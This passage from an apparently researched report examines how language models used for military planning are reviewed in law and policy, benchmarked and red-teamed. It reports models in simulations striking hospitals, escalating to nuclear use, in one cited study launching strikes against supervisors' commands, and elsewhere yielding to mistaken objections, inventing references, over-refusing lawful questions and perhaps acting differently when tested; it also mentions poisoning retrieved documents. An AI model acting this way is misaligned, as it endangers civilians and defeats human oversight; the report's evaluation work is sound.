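Reviewers usually check first whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, as one treaty bans lasers designed to blind. They then apply general rules, under which a weapon fails if it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, or if its user cannot direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

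Machine learning makes those judgements harder. Boulanin cites an earlier SIPRI study that set three conditions for using an autonomous weapon lawfully. People must be able to foresee whether the weapon's effects would break the law, to operate it within the rules on conducting hostilities, and to trace what it did back to a responsible person. Language models make the first and last conditions particularly hard to meet, because even their developers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer.

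A ministry may never review a planning assistant, because the protocol does not define a weapon, means or method of warfare. The assistant does not injure anyone directly, and a commander reads its draft before giving any order, so the ministry can class it with maps and spreadsheets. A general-purpose model is even easier to leave out, since the ministry may have bought it to write memos and staff may have started using it for planning later. Such a model also has no normal, expected use for a lawyer to judge.

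The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision-support systems under Article 36 as well. Her argument is strong for software that nominates targets, but harder to apply to a chatbot that an officer once asked about a river crossing. A duty to review every tool that might influence a plan would cover most of the software in a headquarters.

If lawyers reviewed the assistant, they would probably ask whether it has a current list of hospitals and other protected sites, and whether a legal adviser reads each plan before anyone acts on it. Either precaution might save the clinic. The lawyers would have no reason to ask about the bridge, because an army that sends its own tanks onto a weak bridge causes a disaster but does not violate the law of war. It is also unclear when an updated model becomes a new one that needs another review.

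### Directive 3000.09 and the proposal to extend it

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

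The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. An official told the outlet that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The directive is best understood as a procedure for making officials stop and decide, so its value depends on how often they refuse approval, and the public has no count of refusals. Congress has taken an interest in the exceptions. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

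The planning assistant falls outside the directive because it doesn't select or fire at targets. Even if a weapon includes software that suggests targets, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses the target. Semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need the two senior approvals. People applying the directive would therefore have no reason to look for the invented weight limit or the missing clinic.

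In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software commanding one. Officials still read the definition as covering the drone or the missile, although the software directing many drones at once may soon select targets without a person. The change would close a real gap, but the planning assistant would remain outside the definition because a commander always intervenes, even if only to approve each draft after ten seconds.

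The Pentagon had a chance to settle this when the presidential memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave it 90 days to update the directive. The update was due on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending on 24 July, and no public announcement appears to have followed.

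Members of Congress proposed rules that would cover AI systems used for advice. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its May 2026 draft, covers AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. It lists operational planning, target development, choosing weapons for targets, and recommending attacks. The Pentagon would have to sort such systems by mission, autonomy, human role, and the consequences of an error, then set requirements for approval, testing, training, audit, and periodic review for each category.

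The planning assistant would clearly be covered if the Pentagon had bought it for planning. Testing in proportion to the consequences might reveal the invented weight limit, and an audit trail would help investigators find where the clinic went missing. But the word "intended" could let the department say the section did not apply if the officer had used a general chatbot meant for paperwork. The draft also gives the Pentagon a year to write the policy and does not require it to suspend anything in the meantime. A headquarters could spend that year building its routines around the assistant.

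The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a rival text from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The committee's text would write the directive's review process into law and define more precisely what human judgement requires, including a way to stop the system and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

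The bill that the House committee approved in June still included section 1513, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after the Senate's bill stalled (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. It is unconfirmed whether that text kept section 1513, which was not law on that date.

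### Memorandum 25 and the British approach

The United States had already adopted a rule covering AI that gives advice. National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, came with a framework that sorted AI by how agencies used it. The framework prohibited some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing of the system and close review of its output by trained staff.

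A second category, high-impact uses, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to safety, rights or national security. As minimum practices for these uses, agencies had to assess the risks and benefits in writing, test the system in realistic conditions, obtain an independent evaluation, train its operators and keep monitoring it in service. Officials could waive these practices in some circumstances.

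The assistant would probably have counted as high-impact if the commander relied mainly on its drafts. A realistic test could have exposed the invented weight limit, and training might have kept the staff drafting their own plans. But an agency could avoid the testing and training by describing the drafts as one input among many.

The framework's practical effect is unclear. It was in force when US forces used Claude in Maven against Iran, but there is no public record of whether anyone carried out the required assessments. NSPM-11 then rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which removed the explicit list of prohibited uses and the duty to follow the minimum practices. The Constitution and the law of war still apply, and the new memorandum calls for testing and lawful use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from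 the American privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little detail on how to protect rights.

Some of the lost practices could return. The memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days and asked the policy's writers to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules already require testing and an impact assessment before high-impact use.

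Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, including software that only advises, so it would cover the planning assistant whether or not the assistant counts as a weapon. Each part of the ministry must make a senior officer accountable for its responsible use of AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks against five principles, including reliability, and more serious risks need more senior approval.

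This is probably a better starting point for the planning assistant than Article 36 or Directive 3000.09. A British assessor would have reason to ask who answers for a bad plan and whether the staff understand the tool well enough to challenge it. Those questions could reveal that the staff have lost the habit of drafting, which a lawyer looking for a prohibited weapon would have no reason to notice. But the ministry is assessing its own projects and has published little about the results. Assessors also need evidence from outside the assessment to judge whether the assistant is reliable.

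### Why expert judgement cannot supply a failure rate

An expert can say that the model may invent a bridge's weight limit, but not whether it will do so in one plan out of ten or one out of a thousand. A reviewer who writes "possible" in the likelihood column could mean either. In a headquarters that produces 40 plans a week, one in ten means four bad plans every week, while one in a thousand means about two a year. A commander might accept two a year if an engineer checked every bridge, but at four a week the assistant might not be worth having.

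For hardware, engineers can often estimate the probability of failure from records. If an army has fired ten thousand shells with the same fuse, it knows roughly how often the fuse fails. According to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, past data cannot supply the probability that a given software function will fail, so the standard classifies software by how much control it has. Software that acts on its own needs the most rigorous checks, and software that only informs an operator needs fewer.

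That is reasonable if the operator would notice a mistake. In the brigade, nobody has drafted a plan for weeks, so the commander may be a much weaker safeguard than the standard assumes. Experts can point out this danger but cannot say how many bad drafts a tired officer would catch.

Consulting more experts would not solve the problem, because their experience may come from an older version of the model, and their agreement adds little if they have all read the same few studies. Boulanin counts the lack of robust ways to evaluate reliability among the technology's main problems. To find out how often the assistant invents a bridge's weight limit, someone has to test it on many crossings where the limit is known and count the mistakes.

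## Benchmarks and simulated crises

Such a test is a benchmark. For each crossing, an army engineer would give the planning assistant the kind of reports and maps it would get in service. The engineer would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a mistake, which is harder than it sounds. If the reports for a crossing leave out the limit, the right answer is that the limit is unknown, and a scoring rule that gives no credit for that answer will favour models that make up a number.

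The number of crossings matters too. An assistant that invents the limit in one plan out of ten would still get through 30 crossings without a mistake about 4 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). Thirty clean results are enough to be fairly confident that the error rate is below one in ten. To be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand, the engineer would need about 3,000 error-free crossings. Of the military benchmarks below, those with right answers contain at most about 500 items, so they can catch common faults but can't rule out rare ones.

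Someone then has to check the benchmark itself. If two bridge engineers disagree about the limits, the answer key is unreliable. If the crossings come from a published manual, the answers may be in a model's training data. Testers should shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions, because some models tend to pick the option in a particular position. The most useful check is whether models that score better also do better work in service. It is also the hardest, because it requires service records that outsiders rarely get.

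General benchmarks mostly use fixed questions with clean data, so a headquarters can learn little from them about how a model handles deception or missing reports. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, the number of benchmark studies of language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent dealt with defence, and most of those were about cyberattacks or biosecurity.

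### Three military benchmarks

Multiple choice is the simplest format. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether models know the rules that bind American forces. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote its 519 questions from passages in the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps lesson on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. People then checked that each question's source supported the marked answer and ruled out the others. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions.

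Johns and colleagues list scores for 20 models, from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. With three options per question, random guessing would get about a third right. The models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on clear-cut rules. Refusals were rare, at most 9 questions out of 519. Johns and colleagues count refusals as failures because every question is about lawful conduct, and they suspect that words such as "engage" triggered the models' safety filters.

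The scores probably overstate the models' abilities. In the question about the 15 civilians, one wrong option forbids any attack that would kill a civilian and the other allows the attack without restriction, so a reader who knew no law might still pick the moderate answer. Some questions have little to do with fighting, such as one about what an ethics official should do when another office wants to know the status of a general's financial disclosure. The ranking isn't very informative either, since about seven questions separate the top eight models. A high score also doesn't ensure that a model will apply the rules in practice. The brigade's assistant could answer every question on proportionality correctly and still put artillery beside a clinic that it had left out of its summary.

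In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to the assistant's actual job. They built 136 scenarios from real engagements since 1945, removed the names and places, and asked nine models for a course of action. They discarded scenarios when they found signs that a model had memorised the history behind them. Military law experts wrote checklists for grading the answers, with items such as whether the model had mentioned a particular legal constraint. Three language models then graded the answers using these checklists.

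Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, complying with the law at 92.0 percent of the points where a scenario tested it. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent, and often approved strikes on hospitals with no sign of taking their protected status into account. Compressing the small models lowered their scores further. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent when Li and colleagues stored its weights less precisely to save memory. A unit that expects to lose its network, and therefore wants a model on its own hardware, would have to choose from models like these.

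The researchers also deleted sentences from the scenarios at random, which roughly simulates an omission like the missing clinic. Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences gone, and to 0.52 with 60 percent gone. It fell further, to 0.48, when contradictory reports replaced 40 percent of the tactical information. The models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to rely on the remaining information, such as a comparison of troop numbers, and to sound just as confident.

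The grading is the weak point. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues compared possible judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, and even the best two disagreed with the experts on two of them, or about 7 percent. That disagreement rate is twice the gap between the first and second-place models. A majority vote of three judges may reduce the error, but the order of the leading models remains doubtful. The gap between large and small models, more than 35 points, is much too big for grading errors to explain.

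The refusals in WARBENCH also show why a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. The three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. The refusals seem to depend more on whether a topic is sensitive than on what the law allows.

In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that the college gives its senior officers, because a fixed test doesn't allow follow-up questions. They call the project MilBench, a name it shares with an unrelated Army benchmark. Three faculty panels spoke to each model aloud, asked two or three questions from the official list, and then pressed for examples and challenged weak claims. All four models passed. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.33,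 Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38, and Gemini 3.28.

The follow-up questions revealed more than the grades. ChatGPT described an abolished procurement process as current and made up a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini's answers became repetitive by the third question. When examiners objected, all four models tended to give way instead of defending their position. This does no harm when the objection is correct, but a model that always gives way is no use for catching an officer's mistakes. The panels could measure this tendency by raising deliberately mistaken objections and counting how often each model accepts them.

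The grades are weak evidence because there were only eight examiners, and all of them knew they were grading AI. One examiner gave the models grades in the A range, then rated them below average or failing in a survey. Claude's lead, which Boyce and colleagues report as statistically significant, is less certain than their calculation implies. Each examiner gave three grades for the same performance, and a good impression in one category probably raised the other two grades.

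### What an average leaves out

Most benchmarks report the share of correct answers, so they score a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. The difference matters in a headquarters, because an officer who is told that a bridge's weight limit is unknown can send someone to inspect it.

Suppose two planning assistants each get 80 of 100 weight limits right. For the other 20, the first makes up 12 numbers and answers "I don't know" to the rest, while the second makes up only one. They are equally accurate, but the first is far more dangerous, so a buyer should check how often a model guesses as well as how often it is right. ARMOR 2025 doesn't show how often a model guesses, because Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal.

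An average can also hide how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Users can learn to avoid the few questions a model always fails, but not if it fails on different ones each time. Testers can distinguish these cases by asking every question several times.

Strategic questions often have no right answer, so consistency is one of the few things testers can measure. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), at CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In 76 of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and the wording, ran each version five times on each of eight models with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers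 across all the scenarios.

A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of prompts and Gemini on 13 percent. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model's answers to that prompt varied. Asking five times would show this, and officers could easily be taught to do it.

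The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers, and almost all of these were threats. The average across models was 31 percent when the state was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because states have different doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. They also had no human experts answer the same questions, so it is unclear whether 8 or 23 percent is high.

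### How models play out a crisis

Simulations can show what happens after a model's first decision, which a single question can't. A researcher writes a scenario and gives each model a role, such as the leader of a state or a member of a staff. The models pick their moves, a program or another model works out the consequences, and a summary goes into the next prompt. The cycle repeats, so one harsh move on the second turn can produce a much more dangerous situation by the tenth.

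In one of two 2024 studies that set the pattern for later work, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play invented nations. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), although peaceful moves were more common than escalatory ones. Most of the models also made violent or nuclear moves, though rarely, and Rivera's team found no reliable pattern that would have predicted them.

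Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, which most of this research does not do. They gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The models also adjusted little to differences between opponents. The common claim that language models escalate comes from these two studies, which both tested models that are now several generations old.

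#### Drinkall's study of targeting

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's code to test which targets a model would choose. He preferred a simulation to single questions because some tendencies may appear only over a series of decisions. CSIS's earlier foreign-policy benchmark on escalation and cooperation had used 400 single-question scenarios.

Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six nations for 14 turns. On every turn, each nation picked up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station. Dual-use targets serve both civilians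 and armed forces and can be lawful to attack.

| Model | Average civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 49% to 81% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 19% to 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 7% to 34% |

The last column is there because 30 runs are not many. If Drinkall had run Gemini another 30 times, he might have seen three runs with a civilian strike, or eight, through chance alone. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the range, uses the observed share p, the number of runs n, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

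centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Gemini, p is 5/30 and n is 30, which gives a centre of 0.205 and a half-width of 0.131, so the interval runs from about 7 to 34 percent. If many researchers repeated the study and each calculated an interval this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Llama's interval lies well above Gemini's, so the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's interval overlaps a good deal with Gemini's, and Drinkall's own tests found no clear difference between those two either. The intervals only describe how often these models would choose a civilian strike in this scenario with this menu of options. A menu with fewer strikes might have produced quite different rates.

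Each run offered up to 252 choices (six nations with three actions on each of 14 turns), and a single civilian strike was enough to put the run in the table. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per run. Llama averaged fewer than four and Gemini fewer than one, so the models did avoid these targets most of the time. But an army that used such a model every day would give it many chances to choose a civilian strike.

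The harm also grew as the runs went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use strike a casualty estimate based on three historical attacks, for example 5 deaths for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, with increases for all three models. The estimates are rough, as he acknowledges, and useful only for comparison, but the rise suggests that a short test would have made the models look safer than they were. Dual-use strikes were much more common than civilian ones, at roughly 15 to 17 per run, and differed little between models. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

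The brigade's planning assistant endangered a clinic that it had left out of its summary, whereas the models in the simulation picked a hospital that was clearly labeled as one in their list. Better data would help with the planning assistant's failure but not with the models' choice.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

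In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as putting its forces on alert, and in 95 percent of games both sides did. Each model played a side 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of the 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. There are too few games to rank the models, since the same calculation as before gives overlapping ranges of 60 to 96 percent for Claude and 39 to 84 percent for GPT-5.2. The high rate across all three is harder to dismiss, as is the absence of concessions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved one, even when it was losing, and the mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position.

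Time pressure seems to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons on one of the six sides it played in open-ended games and on all eight it played in games with a deadline. A tester who had tried only open-ended games would have considered it the cautious model. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

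Headlines about the study need careful reading. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rightly criticizes this rule, because random changes that can only make a crisis worse will increase the number of disasters whatever the models do. In both accidental cases, though, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very aggressive move. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is also slightly inaccurate, since 95 percent is Payne's figure for games in which both sides signalled.

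### Objections to the simulations

Critics of this research say that the results come more from the prompt than from the model. The best evidence for this is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They expected escalation when they set two nuclear-armed states against each other over a border, but the models found ways to avoid it. The same happened after they gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

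They ran each version only a few times, and unlike in Payne's games, players wrote their own moves and mostly set their own goals. They say they don't know which difference mattered. A menu can distort the result. Drinkall thinks his menu, half of which was strikes, may have encouraged aggression. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Wording has a less consistent effect. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points but had no clear effect on most of the other models.

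*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models learn from strategists' published work, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down or living with defeat. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private never reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data and running the games again.

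League and Dawson propose an experiment that would settle part of the argument. Using one model and one scenario, it would compare free moves with moves chosen from a menu, and self-chosen goals with assigned ones, over a few hundred runs. Even if it showed that the goal causes the escalation, military users would have little reason to be reassured, because a staff that asks for a plan nearly always states an objective, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is close to how a real order might be worded. They would, however, learn which prompts to be careful with.

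Panda and Reddie also object to calling these exercises wargames, because a wargame is a way of studying human judgement and a game between models involves none. Their objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what presidents would do. It is weaker when a tester wants to know what a tool might recommend, because the test is then meant to study the model's behaviour.

The absence of a human reviewer is a more serious problem for estimating actual harm. No officer in these simulations could refuse a strike, and most officers would presumably refuse one on a refugee camp. The rate of harm depends on how often the model makes a bad recommendation and how often a person accepts it. If one recommendation in 20 is unlawful and officers stop nine out of ten of those, one in 200 gets through. A simulation can measure only the first rate, and measuring the second requires experiments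 with real users. The dangerous recommendations are also likely to be the less obvious ones, such as a strike on a dual-use power station that seems reasonable if no one checks who depends on its electricity.

The models may also behave differently because the prompt reads like a game. Human players do this too, tending to act where real leaders would wait. A model might do it because a prompt about "State Alpha" resembles the wargames and thrillers in its training text, where crises rarely subside. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before, which looks like recitation of history. If models treat simulations as fiction, the results could exaggerate the danger. They could also understate it, if models answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test than they would in daily work. Researchers could check by giving a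 model the same crisis twice, once labelled as a game and once written like ordinary staff messages, and comparing the moves. Armed forces could do this better than academics because they have the real message formats.

Finally, developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were ageing when Drinkall tested them, and none of the military tests described here covers the strongest models of late 2026. The general tendency has persisted as models have changed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and Payne's models were newer still. But findings about one version of a developer's model don't seem to carry over to other versions. Gemini chose the fewest civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations,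 but in Payne's games a later version was the only model to start a strategic nuclear war on purpose. In the nuclear benchmark, another version was both the most likely to recommend no escalation and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

A buyer would therefore do better to keep the test and rerun it on every new version than to rely on a published ranking. Much of the material is already public, including Jensen and colleagues' scenarios and answers, Payne's code, and the War College's examination protocol. But developers can train on anything public, deliberately or not, so armed forces will also need their own scenarios that no supplier has seen, as the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual already advises for other kinds of AI.

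## Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail and adjust their approach to what they see. This can reveal faults that a benchmark misses, because a benchmark puts the same questions to every model and catches only the faults its writers thought of. For example, an officer who notices that the brigade's planning assistant handles bridges poorly can spend the rest of the afternoon testing that weakness.

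Red-teaming takes its name from exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. People who work on generative AI now use the term for almost any organised attempt to get bad answers out of a model. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) admit in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the practice lacks a coherent theory. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that runs such exercises and has run one for the Pentagon.

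### How an exercise works

The organisers start by setting the scope. For the planning assistant, they would decide which version to test, which documents it can search, whom the testers should pretend to be and which harms to look for. "Get the assistant to state a weight limit that is in none of its documents" is a better goal than "Find problems", because two people can agree on whether it happened. Published lists of AI risks are a useful start, but Kennedy and colleagues report that these lists are often criticised as too general for most workplaces. For example, a list may include false information as a risk, but it won't include artillery being placed next to a clinic.

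Testers' backgrounds affect which failures they find. Engineers know how models tend to break, while a bridging officer or a military lawyer will recognise a wrong answer even when it reads well. Some organisers recruit much more widely, as Humane Intelligence did for a 2024 pilot with the standards institute NIST. Any adult living in the United States could sign up, and 457 people did. They tried to make three language models fail in everyday roles, for example by getting harmful food advice from a meal planner.

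Testers record what they typed, the full answer, and the model's version and settings. They should also record the attempts that drew no harmful answer, because otherwise nobody can calculate how often the attempts succeeded.

Someone else then tries to reproduce each fault and grades how much harm it could do and how easily a user would run into it. Reproducing a fault can take several tries because a model's answers vary, and a fault that appears one time in ten still counts. An invented weight limit for a bridge that tanks will cross is severe, unlike a clumsy sentence in the same plan.

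The developer can repair a fault by training the model further, changing its standing instructions or adding a filter. The brigade has other options, such as sending an engineer to check every bridge or not using the assistant for river crossings. Afterwards the testers repeat the original attempts and try variations on them. They also rerun some ordinary tasks, because a repair can cause new faults. For example, an assistant that now refuses every question about bridges would pass the repeated attempts but could not help a brigade plan a river crossing.

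### Attackers and ordinary users

Security red-teaming looks for ways an adversary could manipulate a system or get information out of it. The other main kind looks for harmful or biased answers in ordinary use. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user who was not trying to trick the model gave GPT-3.5 the date of a pregnant patient's last period, 1 September, and asked for the due date. The model answered 30 November, but the right answer was early June.

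If red-teaming finds one reliable way into a system, the system is insecure, because an enemy who finds it too will use it repeatedly. When red-teaming finds mistakes in ordinary use, how often they occur matters much more. A doctor can work with a tool that gets a date wrong once in 50,000 questions, provided that someone checks the dates that matter.

Public accounts of the models on GenAI.mil mostly concern security. Defense One reported that the Pentagon added ChatGPT "after months of security testing". Neither that testing nor the platform's data clearance shows how often the model gets a part number wrong.

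DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER on the security of battlefield AI. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that the agency thought the programme necessary because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. Their results may not show how well the attacks would work in a real operation. A laboratory attack might fail in the field, but an enemy might also combine several weak attacks into a serious one. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

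SABER is meant to build a red team and test it on self-driving ground vehicles, then drones, over about two years. It doesn't cover chatbots. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that companies were already red-teaming large language models but were neglecting older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. He also said that testers had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

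That second point also applies to the planning assistant. An adversary who has no access to the model may still be able to plant a false report among the documents it searches. DARPA does not seem to have published any results yet, and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $4.7 million contract that the agency awarded only in February 2026.

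### The bias bounty

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has also tested language models for harm in ordinary use. Its first public attempt was a bounty, a contest with cash prizes for finding faults. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), it ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 on an open-source chatbot, with $24,000 in prizes. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran the contest and scored the entries. They used a legal definition of bias, which covered any answer that disproportionately affected a federally protected group.

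The best account of the contest is *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, who blogs as securingdev. Contestants had to invent plausible military uses and show the model favouring or disadvantaging a protected group. The first 35 to produce five valid findings went on to compete for the money. According to the winner, the model discriminated against pregnant women, tended to assume that senior officers were men, and made biased choices when selecting people for officer training or deciding whose complaint to escalate.

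The winner's complaints about the grading are at least as useful as the findings. Graders threw out some entries because the model had hedged with a word like "might" or "likely". They confirmed others, then dropped them after the client said, without explanation, that it saw no bias. They also reversed their acceptance of about a dozen entries after the contestant asked for a correction to their priority. The organisers changed some rules between the two rounds. This is one contestant's account, and the blog credits the organisers with trying something new, but it suggests that the number of findings counted as valid depended a good deal on who was grading.

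Some of the evidence was also weaker than it looked. The model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which securingdev offers as proof of bias. The odds of that happening at random are about one in a billion, so the choice wasn't random, but a model that always took the first three names on the list would do the same. To show bias, a tester has to change a candidate's sex or age, leave everything else alone and see whether the choice changes. The winner reports moving towards this sort of controlled comparison as the contest went on.

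### The military medicine pilot

In autumn 2024 the CDAO ran a larger exercise with Humane Intelligence and the military health system. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot, and reported over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

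Both uses were plausible. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that military medicine already had more than 120 AI projects under way by January 2024, and that some used language processing to speed up the review of clinical notes.

In DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), a spokesperson said that volunteers acted out realistic situations, such as summarising a patient's record or asking for clinical advice. They used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. That was sensible, but invented records are probably tidier than real ones, which contain contradictions, old diagnoses and other people's abbreviations. A model that did well in the exercise could still do badly with real records.

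The organisers hid the models' names during the test so that participants would not favour one, which is good practice. The spokesperson gave the same reason for not naming the models afterwards, but it makes much less sense then, because a military hospital cannot use the results to choose a model unless it knows which results belong to which model.

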